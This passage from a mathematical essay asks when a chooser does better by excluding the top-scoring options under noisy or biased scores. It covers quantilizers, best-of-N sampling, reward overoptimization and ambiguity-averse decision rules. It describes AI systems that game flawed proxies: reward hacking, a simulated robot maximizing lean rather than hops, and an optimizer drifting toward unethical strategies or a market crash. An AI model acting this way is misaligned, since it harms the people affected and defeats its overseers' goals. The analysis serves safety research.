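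At a correlation of 0.8, rank accuracy, which measures how well a score orders options overall, was still 0.828. A chooser who had checked only how well the score ordered typical pairs would have had little warning of the decline. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, there was no decline up to N = 512, although the theorem implies one in a larger pool.

The pool size needed depends heavily on how unequal the errors are. If the worse restaurants in the example had an error s.d. of 1.5 instead of 2, only scores above 10.3 would indicate a worse-than-average restaurant, and about one restaurant in 87,000 scores that high. With an s.d. of 1.1, the threshold would be around 26, which no restaurant would reach. A visitor to a city of 1,000 restaurants would therefore have reason to exclude the top scorers only if they suspected that the errors were very unequal.

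Noise can also grow towards both ends of the range without doing harm. Gui and colleagues simulated errors proportional to the true value's distance from zero, with the best and worst values equally far from it. The s² terms for the best and worst options are then equal, the next term favours the best, and the simulations showed no decline. If the worst value is further from zero than the best, the same kind of error drives the top scorer's true value down to the worst value.

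Gui and colleagues generalize this for options that are either good or bad. The group with the heavier-tailed scores dominates among the highest-scoring options. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread dominates. If the spreads are also equal, the group with the higher average score dominates.

Competition gives one reason to expect worse options to be noisier. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which many firms compete for the best performance and each firm's performance is normally distributed with its own mean and variance. As the number of competitors grows without limit, the winner is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. A firm with a low mean has little chance of winning otherwise, so it has a motive to take large risks. In the selection model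 of Denrell and colleagues, skill is unrelated to risk-taking, and the longest-surviving firms are only average. If weak firms take larger risks, the winners can be below average.

### The break-even share of defective options

Most options may have reliable scores while a few have a serious defect that their scores don't reflect. For example, a restaurant with excellent food and a contaminated kitchen can get a very high rating. A short calculation shows how common such restaurants must be before trimming raises true expected value.

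Take a visitor who draws at random from a pool of top scorers and considers excluding the very top slice. Let sound restaurants in that slice be worth h on average, and sound restaurants in the rest of the pool be worth k, which is lower. A defective restaurant is worth L less than a sound one with the same score. If a share d of the top slice is defective, and nothing below the cut is, the slice is worth h − d × L on average. Excluding it helps when this is less than k, which means

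d > (h − k) / L

The right-hand side is the *break-even share*. In the earlier normal example, a visitor who draws from the top 10% and considers excluding the top 1% gives up a gap h − k of about 0.72. If a defect lowers a restaurant's value by L = 10, the break-even share is about 7% of the excluded slice, or seven restaurants per 10,000 in the city. If 20% of the slice were defective, excluding the slice would raise the value of the draw from 1.04 to 1.17.

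Trimming looks easy to justify here because L = 10 is such a large loss, ten times the s.d. of true value among ordinary restaurants. A loss that size might describe food poisoning. For a defect that lowers true value by 2, such as a long wait for a table, the break-even share is 36%. For one that lowers it by less than 0.72, trimming would not raise expected true value even if every restaurant in the top slice had the defect.

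Defects below the cut weaken the case further. If a share d′ of the rest of the pool is defective too, the condition becomes

d − d′ > (h − k) / L

If 5% of the restaurants below the cut are defective, trimming helps only if more than 12% of those above it are. If defects are equally common above and below the cut, trimming never helps, however bad the defects are, because the visitor runs the same risk either way and gives up the better of the non-defective restaurants. To justify trimming, the visitor needs a reason to expect defects to be more common above the cut.

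For a visitor who takes the top scorer, a smaller difference in defect risk is enough to justify excluding it. Among 100 options in the normal example, the top scorer is worth about 0.25 more than the runner-up, so with L = 10, excluding it breaks even when it is 2.5 percentage points more likely than the runner-up to be defective.

An example from the AI Safety Camp team shows one reason why unreliable options can be common among those with the highest scores. Some actions are safe and the rest are unsafe. The score tracks true value closely for safe actions but is almost unrelated to it for unsafe ones. The scores of unsafe actions also vary so widely that these actions become common at the extremes, and expected true value falls there. A chooser with correct beliefs about the two kinds of action could avoid the unsafe ones. The team found that expected true value still fell when the chooser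 had only estimated beliefs, which were informative about safe actions but not about unsafe ones.

Here the loss L grows with the score, because an unsafe action is worth about the average whatever its score. If the unsafe actions in the normal example are worth 0 and all of them are in the top 1%, where safe actions are worth 1.88, the break-even share is 0.72/1.88, or 38%. So for trimming to raise expected value, unsafe actions must make up a much larger share of the top when their scores are merely meaningless than when the actions are disastrous.

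### Hidden penalties and large searches

Defects can also be more common among the top-scoring options because they raise the score. *An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI system that searches many business strategies for the highest apparent return. Some strategies are unethical, meaning that customers or regulators may later impose a penalty that the apparent return leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, motor insurers reportedly quoted higher premiums to a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than to an otherwise identical John Smith.

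If ethical and unethical strategies are equally profitable after penalties, the unethical ones have higher apparent returns, because those returns leave out the penalties. Penalties also vary, which tends to make the apparent returns of unethical strategies more spread out. Beale and colleagues write Δ for the difference in mean apparent return and 1 + γ for the ratio of the spreads, and ask how much searching for the highest apparent return multiplies the odds of picking an unethical strategy. If 5% of strategies are unethical, multiplying the odds by 10 raises the chance of picking one to about 35%.

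As the number of strategies grows, the answer depends on the tail of the returns:

| Distribution of returns | Unethical strategies have a higher mean only | Unethical strategies have a larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | the top pick is almost certainly unethical | the top pick is almost certainly unethical |
| Exponential with scale 1 | odds multiplied by e^Δ | the top pick is almost certainly unethical |
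| Log-normal | odds unchanged | the top pick is almost certainly unethical |
| Pareto or Student-t with tail exponent ν | odds unchanged | odds multiplied by (1 + γ)^ν |

With ν = 7, a 5% larger spread multiplies the odds by about 1.4, and a 50% larger spread multiplies them by about 17.

Light tails protect a chooser against independent errors, but here they produce the worst result. Both effects follow from the same mathematics. With normal distributions, a small constant advantage matters more at higher scores, so the options that have it make up most of the top of the ranking. These are the best options if the advantage comes from true value, but the unethical ones if it comes from a hidden penalty.

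An earlier version of the paper, *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019), reports simulations with 10,000 strategies, of which 10% are unethical. The last two columns use a Student-t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, whose tails are somewhat heavier than normal:

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Top pick unethical, normal | Share of top 200, normal | Top pick unethical, Student-t | Share of top 200, Student-t |
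|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean higher by 0.5 | 41% | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Spread larger by 20% | 54% | 20% | 34% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 39% | 50% | 32% |

These figures do not show that trimming would raise expected returns. For the row with normal returns where only the mean is higher, suppose that each unethical strategy carries a penalty of exactly 0.5, which accounts for the whole difference in means, and that ethical strategies earn what they appear to earn. If a share p of the strategies with apparent return s are unethical, the expected true return is s − 0.5p. For normal returns, p rises at a rate of 0.5 × p × (1 − p) per unit of s, which is at most 0.125. The value curve therefore has a slope of at least 1 − 0.5 × 0.125, or about 0.94. Because the curve always rises, trimming can only lower the expected return, even though the top pick is unethical 41%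 of the time.

Trimming helps only if the penalty is much larger than the boost to the apparent return. In the normal case with both advantages, 39% of the top 200 strategies are unethical, against about 20% of the next 800. The average apparent return is 0.93 higher in the top 200. A chooser who draws from the top 1,000 therefore gains by excluding the top 200 only if the average penalty in both groups exceeds 0.93/0.19, or about 4.9 times the s.d. of ethical returns. Penalties that large are possible. Beale and colleagues put the penalties on banks for misconduct at over $276 billion. A chooser who regards unethical strategies as unacceptable at any profit would also set L far above the financial penalty.

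Beale and colleagues would ideally include ethics in the objective. Otherwise, they suggest that people inspect the strategies with the highest apparent returns, where the problems are likely to be, rather than discard them unseen. The share of inspected strategies that are unethical also gives a rough estimate of how common unethical strategies are overall. If 35% of those inspected are unethical and the search multiplies the odds of picking an unethical strategy by 10, about 5% of all strategies are unethical.

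The simulations also show that the share of unethical options in a wide slice can understate the share at the very top. With both advantages and normal returns, 39% of the top 200 are unethical, while the top pick is unethical 87% of the time. A break-even calculation for a chooser who always takes the top scorer therefore needs the share among top picks, not the average over a slice.

### When success feeds on itself

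A ranking can go wrong even when none of the top scorers is defective or dishonest. Suppose a site asks 50 diners at each restaurant whether they recommend it. Half the restaurants please 80% of diners and half please 50%, and this percentage is a restaurant's true value. At 90% of the restaurants, the diners answer independently. At the other 10%, each diner copies the one before, so all 50 answers match the first.

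Independent diners at a restaurant that pleases 80% of them give it 50 recommendations only about once in 70,000 times. Nearly every perfect record therefore comes from copying. A copied perfect record contains one real opinion, and one favourable opinion raises a restaurant's expected true value only from 65% to

(0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.5²) / 0.65 ≈ 68%

A restaurant with 40 recommendations almost certainly pleases 80% of its diners. In this city, 6.5% of restaurants have perfect records. A random pick from the top 20% pleases about 76% of its diners on average, and excluding the perfect records raises this to 80%. The top scorers are still better than a random restaurant, unlike in the city with erratic kitchens. They would be worse only if copying were more common at bad restaurants.

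Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model of this kind in 2012. As Liu and Tsay explain it, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success makes later success more likely, for example through word of mouth. Merit varies less than the strength of this reinforcement, so an extreme result indicates strongly reinforced early luck more than merit, and the second-best performers have the highest expected merit and the best prospects. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, the most skilled players in Denrell and Liu's game averaged about 40 successes in 50 rounds, and players with more successes were less skilled on average.

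Merit may vary little because earlier rounds of selection have removed the weakest candidates. Liu and Tsay trace this part of the argument to a 1977 model by March, which was tested against the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin. The chances of promotion and dismissal there were the same for every superintendent, which is what one would expect if earlier selection had left them nearly equal in skill.

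The clearest evidence for a reversal comes from pop music. Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to reach no higher than about 40th to 45th place on average. Acts that had reached places 22 to 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single, and Liu and Tsay say record labels should try to sign those acts instead. An advantage of this comparison is that nobody has to judge talent. But labels earn money from sales rather than ranks, and a small chance of another enormous hit could make a top-20 act worth more even if its next single ranks lower on average.

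Liu and Tsay also cite evidence that the highest earners have lower average cognitive ability than people who earn somewhat less. That is a reversal if the chooser wants cognitive ability, but not if the chooser wants whatever produces high earnings.

Reinforcement can put the reversal in the middle of the ranking instead of at the top. Liu and Tsay surveyed academics in management and psychology about the impact of published papers. Among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, more citations sometimes went with fewer votes for impact. Their model reproduces this dip. In it, mediocre papers reach the dip through early luck and strong reinforcement, while papers with slightly fewer citations tend to be better but had bad luck early on. Someone looking for important papers would gain by searching just below the dip, but the ranking is still sound at the very top in this model,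 so excluding the most cited papers would discard some of the best.

### Why tail weight does not settle the outcome

When true values are bounded and errors are independent of them, the tail of the error distribution determines whether the expected true value of options with extreme scores approaches the maximum, levels off below it, or returns to the average. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and give two examples in which the relationship between value and error also matters.

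In the first, true value and error are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance c. Expected true value is then a straight line in the score s:

E[V | U = s] = s × (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_E² + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that expected true value grows without limit as the cutoff rises if true value has a larger variance than the error. By the formula, this growth happens exactly when the covariance c is greater than −σ_V². A larger variance for true value guarantees this, because the size of the covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is then smaller than σ_V².

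The condition can fail when true value and error are jointly normal. For example, if true value has an s.d. of 1, the error has an s.d. of 2 and their correlation is −0.75, then c is −1.5 and the slope is −0.25, so a restaurant's expected true value falls without limit as its score rises. Because the relationship is a straight line, the score is negatively correlated with true value across the whole city, and a visitor could discover this from a modest number of ordinary meals. An overall positive correlation is therefore enough to rule out trimming under joint normality, but not in general.

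Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that when score and true value are jointly normal, their correlation among options scoring above a cutoff approaches zero as the cutoff rises. They call this benign when true value keeps growing anyway. In the normal example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 overall and only about 0.14 among options that score above 10, yet those options are still worth half their scores on average. A weak correlation among top scorers is therefore no reason to exclude them.

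Their other example has an exponential true value with mean 1 and an error with a power-law tail. In its simplest form, a restaurant worth v has an error above x with probability exp(−v(x − 1)), for every x above 1. An error above 101 has a 37% chance at a restaurant worth 0.01, but only about a 10^−44 chance at one worth 1. Averaged over all restaurants, the chance of an error above x is 1/x. Restaurants scoring above 100 are worth about 0.01, whereas they would be worth about 1, the city average, if errors had this same overall distribution but were independent of true value.

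Majka and El-Mhamdi find that a lighter error tail makes the decline faster. If x² replaces x in the formula, errors above x have probability 1/x² instead of 1/x, and restaurants scoring above 100 are worth only about 0.0001. At equal scores, this reverses the usual pattern, in which heavier tails do more damage. But equal scores are not equally selective. A score above 100 puts a restaurant in the top 1% with the heavier tail and in the top 0.01% with the lighter one. With the heavier tail, the top 0.01% score above 10,000, and they too are worth about 0.0001. A visitor who picks from the top 0.01% therefore does equally badly with either tail.

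## Choosing for the worst case: which kinds of ambiguity lead to trimming

A visitor may suspect that the best-rated restaurants are bad without knowing how likely that is. Decision theorists call this *ambiguity*. The best-known rule for it, maxmin expected utility, ranks choices by how well they do under the least favourable model that the chooser can't rule out. Although this rule is cautious, it often doesn't exclude suspicious top scorers. Whether it does depends on what the chooser assumes about the errors in the scores.

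### Ellsberg's urns

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, but the player doesn't know how many of each. The player wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

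No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers black from urn A to black from urn B must think urn B gives black less than half the time. By the same reasoning, they must think it gives red less than half the time, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the player knows too little about urn B to form one prior, and so considers a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 40% to 60%, and utility equals money, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $40, while a bet on urn A is worth $50.

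The player can do better with urn B by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. This plan wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50. This hedge works only if the player evaluates the whole plan before tossing the coin. A maxmin chooser may likewise prefer drawing at random from several restaurants to picking any one of them.

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, separate ambiguity from two other kinds of uncertainty. Risk means unknown outcomes with known probabilities, such as a restaurant's luck with reviewers when the visitor knows how much luck varies. Ambiguity means not knowing how much weight to give each of several probability models, such as one where top restaurants buy their reviews and one where they don't. Misspecification means that the models are wrong in unknown ways.

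### The axioms and the formula

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the maxmin rule from five conditions on preferences:

- The chooser can compare any two choices, and the comparisons are transitive.
- If one choice is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and another mixture is worse.
- A choice that is at least as good as another in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall.
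- Mixing two choices in the same proportion with the same sure outcome doesn't change which of them is better.
- A chooser who is indifferent between two choices likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one.

The fourth condition is weaker than the usual independence axiom, which covers mixtures with any third choice. It covers only mixtures with a sure outcome, because these cannot create a hedge. Other mixtures can, as in the coin toss. The player is indifferent between betting on black and on red from urn B, but mixing the bet on black equally with a bet on red creates a hedge, while mixing the bet on red with itself leaves it unchanged.

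Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences meet these conditions if and only if the chooser ranks every choice f by

J(f) = the lowest value of E_P[u(f)] over all probability models P in a set C

where u is a utility function and C is a closed, convex set of models, called the ambiguity set here. If the chooser isn't indifferent between all choices, the preferences determine C uniquely. To apply the formula to a ranking, take true value as utility and let a choice be a lottery over the options. J is then the lottery's *guaranteed value*, its expected true value under the worst model in the set.

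The theorem doesn't specify which models belong in the set. If the value curve rises under every model in the set, trimming cannot raise expected true value under any of them, so it cannot raise the guaranteed value. Trimming can therefore help a maxmin chooser only if the set contains a model with a reversal, though, as quantilizers show, including one does not guarantee that trimming helps.

### A cap on average overestimation

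Taylor's case for quantilizers concerns scores that leave out some hidden harm. MIRI gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose the chooser knows only that scores never underestimate true value and that, across the base distribution, they overestimate it by at most k on average. The chooser doesn't know which options' scores are too high.

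Write b_i for the probability of option i in the base distribution and p_i for its probability in the chooser's lottery. The largest error that option i can have on its own is k/b_i, and it then costs the chooser p_i × k/b_i on average. The worst arrangement puts all of the error on the option with the largest ratio p_i/b_i, so

guaranteed value = average score of the draw − k × (largest p_i/b_i)

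For a draw from the top share q, the largest ratio is 1/q, and the loss is at most k/q. This is Taylor's bound.

The formula also shows why the best lottery is a quantilizer. If the largest ratio is fixed at 1/q, the loss is fixed too, and no option can have more than b_i/q of the probability. The best lottery is then the one with the highest average score. It gives the highest-scoring option its full b_i/q, then does the same for the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a draw from the top share q, including the highest-scoring options.

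Take ten equally likely options with scores from 1 to 10, and let k be 0.9, so that the ten errors add up to at most 9:

| Options in the draw | Average score | Largest average loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 7 to 10 | 8.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 5 to 10 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 6 to 9 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 7 to 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

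Drawing from the top four guarantees 6.25. Shifting the pool down to options 6 to 9 lowers the guarantee by 1 point, and excluding option 10 without replacing it lowers the guarantee by 1.25. Neither change protects the chooser, because all 9 points of error could just as well be on option 9.

No lottery can guarantee more than 6.25 here. Suppose the scores of the top four options are too high by 3.75, 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75. These errors add up to 9 and make all four options worth 6.25. The other six score at most 6 and are worth no more than their scores, so every lottery has an expected value of at most 6.25.

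The same cap gives a guarantee for best-of-N. An option at the very top of the ranking is about N times as likely to win as to come up in a single draw, so the loss is at most N × k. Removing the top share t first raises this limit to N × k/(1 − t) and also lowers the winner's score, so trimming makes the guarantee worse.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when scores can also underestimate true value, with k now a cap on the average overestimate after subtracting the underestimates. The best rule depends on which errors have a limit:

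- **A limit on underestimates only.** A quantilizer still gives the best guarantee. If the ten scores can be up to 1 point too low, the best pool grows from four options to six and guarantees 5.33.
- **A limit on overestimates only.** The best rule is either to take the top scorer or to draw from the whole base distribution. If scores are at most 4 points too high, these guarantee 6 and 4.6. Drawing from the top four guarantees only 4.5, because all four scores could be 4 points too high if the score of an option outside the pool is 7 points too low.
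- **No limit on either.** Only a draw from the whole base distribution has any guarantee, which is again 4.6. With any other lottery, a huge overestimate of an option that the lottery favours could cancel out against a huge underestimate of one that it neglects.

Excluding the top options is not the best rule in any of these cases. Carey also warns against adding a bonus for typical behaviour to the score and then taking the single best option. When the options form a continuous range, each one has zero probability in the base distribution, so a cap on the average error doesn't limit the error of any single option.

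### Why limits on overall accuracy keep the top

An average cap is one of many limits that treat equally likely options alike, and no such limit leads a maxmin chooser to trim. Suppose a lottery gives option 9 a higher probability than option 10. Swapping the two probabilities raises the average score. It doesn't change the largest possible loss, because if the limit allows a set of errors, it also allows that set with the errors of options 9 and 10 swapped. The new lottery therefore has a higher guaranteed value. A trimmed lottery gives option 10 no chance, so it can always be improved this way.

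A cap on the mean squared error is another limit of this kind. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for choosing among a language model's answers. Their rule draws an option with probability proportional to its base probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, and never draws options below the threshold. If the ten scores have a root-mean-square error of at most 1.73, the best threshold is 6. The rule then draws options 10, 9, 8 and 7 with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the guaranteed value is 6.

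Huang and colleagues prove that no method with the same information can improve on the worst-case guarantee of this kind of rule by more than a constant factor. Under the same cap, the possible loss from best-of-N grows with the square root of N.

Relative entropy leads to a third rule. The relative entropy of a lottery is the average of log(p_i/b_i) over its draws, and it measures how far the lottery departs from the base distribution. Many methods for training AI systems maximize the average score minus 1/β times this quantity. As Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show, the result is the same as maximizing guaranteed value over all errors e_i that satisfy

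Σ b_i × exp(β × e_i) ≤ 1

The best lottery makes each p_i proportional to b_i × exp(β × score). An exponential is never zero, so this rule changes the probabilities but excludes no option that the base distribution includes. With β = 1, option 10 has a 63% chance, option 9 has 23% and option 1 has less than 0.01%. The guaranteed value is 8.16.

That guarantee rests on an odd worst case in which errors make all ten options worth 8.16, including the one with a score of 1. The constraint requires errors to average zero or less across the base distribution, so overestimates at the top must be offset by underestimates elsewhere. It also rules out very large overestimates. With β = 1, an option with a one-in-a-million base probability can have an error of at most log(1,000,000), or 13.8, while a cap of 0.9 on the average error would allow an error of 900,000. Huang and colleagues note that exponential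 reweighting can fail to achieve the guarantee their own rule provides.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a known correlation r between score and true value across the base distribution. They derive the lottery's worst-case advantage over a draw from the base distribution, measured in standard deviations of true value:

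r × a − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − a²)

Here a is the average score of the draw, in standard deviations above the base average, and χ² is the average of (p_i/b_i − 1)² over the base distribution. If the ratio p_i/b_i rises linearly with the score, χ² equals a², the second term is zero, and the advantage is exactly r × a, wherever the errors are.

For the ten options and a correlation of 0.5, the best lottery gives each option a probability proportional to its score minus 1. Option 10 gets the largest chance, 20%, and the lottery guarantees an advantage of 0.32 standard deviations. A positive correlation was the weakest condition on the ladder and ruled out nothing about expected value, but it does rule out trimming for a maxmin chooser who knows nothing else. This is because the top option is bad in some of the models compatible with a positive correlation, and the options just below it are bad in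 others.

### Separate bounds for each option

The result changes if the chooser trusts some scores less than others. Suppose scores up to 8 are at most 0.5 too high, but the score of 9 could be 4 too high and the score of 10 could be 8 too high. The guaranteed values of the top three options are then:

| Score | Largest overestimate | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 |
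| 10 | 8 | 2 |

A maxmin chooser picks the option with a score of 8, which amounts to trimming the top two. Drawing at random doesn't help, because all the options can be as bad as their individual bounds allow at once. The same model is therefore worst for every lottery, and the chooser maximizes expected value under it. Trimming follows whenever the bound grows faster than the score. Lower-confidence-bound methods also rank options by score minus a margin for error.

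According to AISafety.info, a proof in favour of cutting off a quantilizer's top would need extra assumptions. Separate bounds that widen at the top are one example. A chooser needs a reason to adopt these bounds, such as having few past outcomes for options with very high scores.

These bounds can also be too pessimistic. In the example, the worst case includes errors of 4 and 8 on the top two options. If the chooser also knows that all ten errors add up to at most 3, an even draw from options 9 and 10 guarantees 9.5 − 1.5 = 8, more than the 7.5 from option 8. Knowing that the scores are accurate overall can therefore justify keeping the top options.

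*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) makes a similar change for language models. It looks for the single worst reward function in a confidence region around the estimated one, instead of assuming the worst for each answer separately. The errors on different answers then have to be consistent with one another, because they all come from the same reward function.

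### Gillen's bound

Jeremy Gillen's 2023 rule, described earlier as a form of soft optimization, uses information about both overall accuracy and the reliability of individual scores. The chooser has a forecast for each option, which is a probability distribution over its true value. The *surprise* of a true value is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave it. The chooser knows that average surprise across the base distribution is below some limit, perhaps from checking the forecasts against outcomes not used to make them.

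Suppose each forecast is normal, centred on the score, with s.d. σ. Apart from a constant, an error e then has a surprise of

e²/(2σ²) + log(σ/σ_min)

where σ_min is the smallest s.d. of any forecast. The second term ensures that a vague forecast never counts as a perfect one. This quantity is never negative, so Taylor's argument applies to it. If its average across the base distribution is at most S, its average in a draw from any share q of the options is at most S/q. Gillen's rule picks the lottery with the highest guaranteed value under this second limit.

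Let σ be 0.5 for options 1 to 9 and 4 for option 10, and let S be 0.8. A 4-point overestimate adds 32 to the surprise at option 9 but only 0.5 at option 10, so only option 10 can have a large error without exceeding the limit. Drawing from the top four options guarantees 4.98. Excluding option 10 from this pool raises the guarantee to 6.85. Drawing evenly from options 8 and 9 raises it to 7.09, the highest guarantee of any evenly drawn pool.

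For normal forecasts, the largest average loss under the second limit depends on the average of σ² across the lottery. An option therefore helps or hurts roughly according to its score minus a multiple of σ², and the best lottery excludes options with high enough error variance. Gillen likewise found, in toy examples with beta distributions, that the best lottery excludes the top options where the estimate is too noisy.

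That exclusion results partly from using the simplified limit S/q, which follows from the original limit but is looser, as Gillen acknowledges. If the chooser in the normal example uses the original limit, the best lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, divided by σ². Option 10 then has a chance of about 2% instead of none, and the guaranteed value is 7.41. Excluding option 10 lowers this value by only about 0.02, so trimming is almost as good as the best rule.

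Relative entropy can also lead to trimming if it limits the forecasts instead of the lottery. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) consider a decision maker who has one approximate model and fears that the truth differs from it by a limited relative entropy. Suppose a visitor must pick one restaurant, has normally distributed forecasts, and penalizes each departure from them by θ per unit of relative entropy. The worst case then lowers the restaurant's value by σ²/(2θ). With θ = 2, option 10 counts as 6 and option 9 as 8.94, so the visitor passes over the top scorer.

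### Guaranteed value and expected value

When maxmin recommends trimming, it raises the guaranteed value. Whether it also raises expected true value depends on how likely the feared model is. Suppose that with probability π every option in the top slice is worth L less than it would otherwise be. The earlier break-even condition then applies to π instead of to the share of the slice that is defective, so excluding the slice raises expected value when

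π > (h − k) / L

with h and k again the average values of sound options in the slice and in the rest of the pool. In the normal example with L = 10, the threshold is again about 7%. For a single meal, a chance π that the whole slice is bad is as risky on average as a slice in which a share π is bad. Over many meals the two differ, because a visitor who keeps choosing from the slice has either almost no bad meals or nothing else, and will soon find out which.

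A maxmin visitor who considers both models possible excludes the slice whenever L is greater than h − k, however small π is. For example, if π is really 5%, excluding the top 1% from a draw on the top 10% lowers expected value by only about 0.02 but raises the guaranteed value by 0.93.

Maxmin can also sacrifice a lot of expected value. In the example with separate error bounds, suppose that the scores are either all exact or, with probability π, all too high by their maximum amounts. The top three options then have expected values of 10 − 8π, 9 − 4π and 8 − 0.5π. Option 10 is best when π is below 25%, option 9 when π is between 25% and about 29%, and option 8 when π is higher. Maxmin picks option 8 in every case. At π = 5%, option 8 is worth 7.98 and option 10 is worth 9.6, so maxmin gives up 1.6 points of expected value.

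A chooser often knows something about π without knowing it exactly. If π is known to lie between 5% and 20%, the ambiguity set contains only models in that range. The worst of these has π = 20%, which makes the options worth 8.4, 8.2 and 7.9, so a maxmin chooser now picks option 10. Because the feared model is worse for every option, a maxmin chooser trims only if the upper end of the range is above the threshold. A vague suspicion therefore supports trimming only if the chooser cannot rule out that it is fairly likely to be true.

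Maxmin can also keep the top option when excluding it would raise expected value. Suppose the errors in the ten options, which add up to at most 9, are probably 0.9 each, but with probability π all 9 points are on option 10. Option 10 is then worth 9.1 − 8.1π and option 9 is worth 8.1 + 0.9π, so someone who takes the top scorer does better by excluding option 10 once π exceeds 11%. The maxmin quantilizer still includes option 10 and averages only 7.6 − 1.35π, because it guards against errors anywhere in the ranking and doesn't use what this chooser knows about where they are likely to be.

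Carey's experiments also show that quantilizers' performance can differ from what the theory guarantees. Carey compared quantilizers on three tasks with imitation of human demonstrations and with reinforcement-learning agents that maximized a flawed score. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. The quantilizers achieved more true reward than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. With q at 1%, they also did much better than imitation in the hopping task, where the theory gave them no guarantee. In video pinball, the only task where they had a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the rule in the theorem, and none of them excluded the best-looking options.

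Hansen and Sargent warn that a chooser who relies only on best guesses ignores bad possibilities worth considering, while one who attends only to bad outcomes may adopt extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. Two other rules take some account of how well a choice does when the feared model is false.

### Minimax regret

Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that *minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage suggested in 1954, is a different criterion from maxmin. A choice's regret under a given model is the value of the best option under that model minus the value of the choice. The chooser picks the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

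With the separate error bounds, and only the two models in which the scores are all exact or all too high by their maximum amounts, the regrets are:

| Choice | Regret if scores are exact | Regret if errors are at their maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Option 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Option 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Option 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Option 9 with probability 4/7, option 8 with probability 3/7 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The lottery in the last row has the lowest maximum regret. It excludes only option 10, while maxmin excludes option 9 as well. Minimax regret counts the point or two the chooser forgoes if the scores are right, which maxmin ignores.

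If option 9 were unavailable, the best lottery would pick option 10 with probability 27% and option 8 otherwise. Whenever there are only two options and each is better under one of the models, minimax regret gives both a positive probability. The top option's probability is g/(g + l), where g is its advantage in the ordinary case and l is its disadvantage in the feared case. Option 10 is excluded completely here only because option 9 is a better compromise. Minimax regret can be applied without a value for π, but its answer also maximizes expected value at exactly one value of π, 2/7 (about 29%), where options 8 and 9 are equally good.

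### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a rule between expected value and maxmin. The chooser puts probabilities μ on the models and ranks each choice f by

E_μ[ φ( E_P[u(f)] ) ]

The inner average is the expected utility of the choice under one model P. The function φ transforms this value, and the outer average runs over all the models. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, a loss under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the chooser dislikes ambiguity.

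How much probability the feared model needs before trimming is worthwhile therefore depends on φ. For a chooser who must pick one of the top three options in the example with separate bounds, the thresholds are:

| φ(x) | Option 10 is best up to | Option 9 is best up to | Option 8 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 25% | 28.6% | above 28.6% |
| √x | 16.5% | 25.5% | above 25.5% |
| log x | 10.3% | 22.5% | above 22.5% |
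| −e^(−x) | 0.06% | 3.3% | above 3.3% |

As the function becomes more concave, the thresholds fall towards zero and the choice approaches the maxmin choice. A moderate dislike of ambiguity, such as a square-root function represents, lowers the threshold for excluding option 10 by about a third. A suspicion with a 5% probability would still not justify trimming in the first three rows.

Klibanoff and colleagues say their model separates ambiguity, which is a matter of the chooser's beliefs, from the chooser's attitude to it, which φ describes. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, uses two Ellsberg-style thought experiments to argue that the model's foundations don't support this separation. The model's proponents reply that the experiments pose no problem for it.

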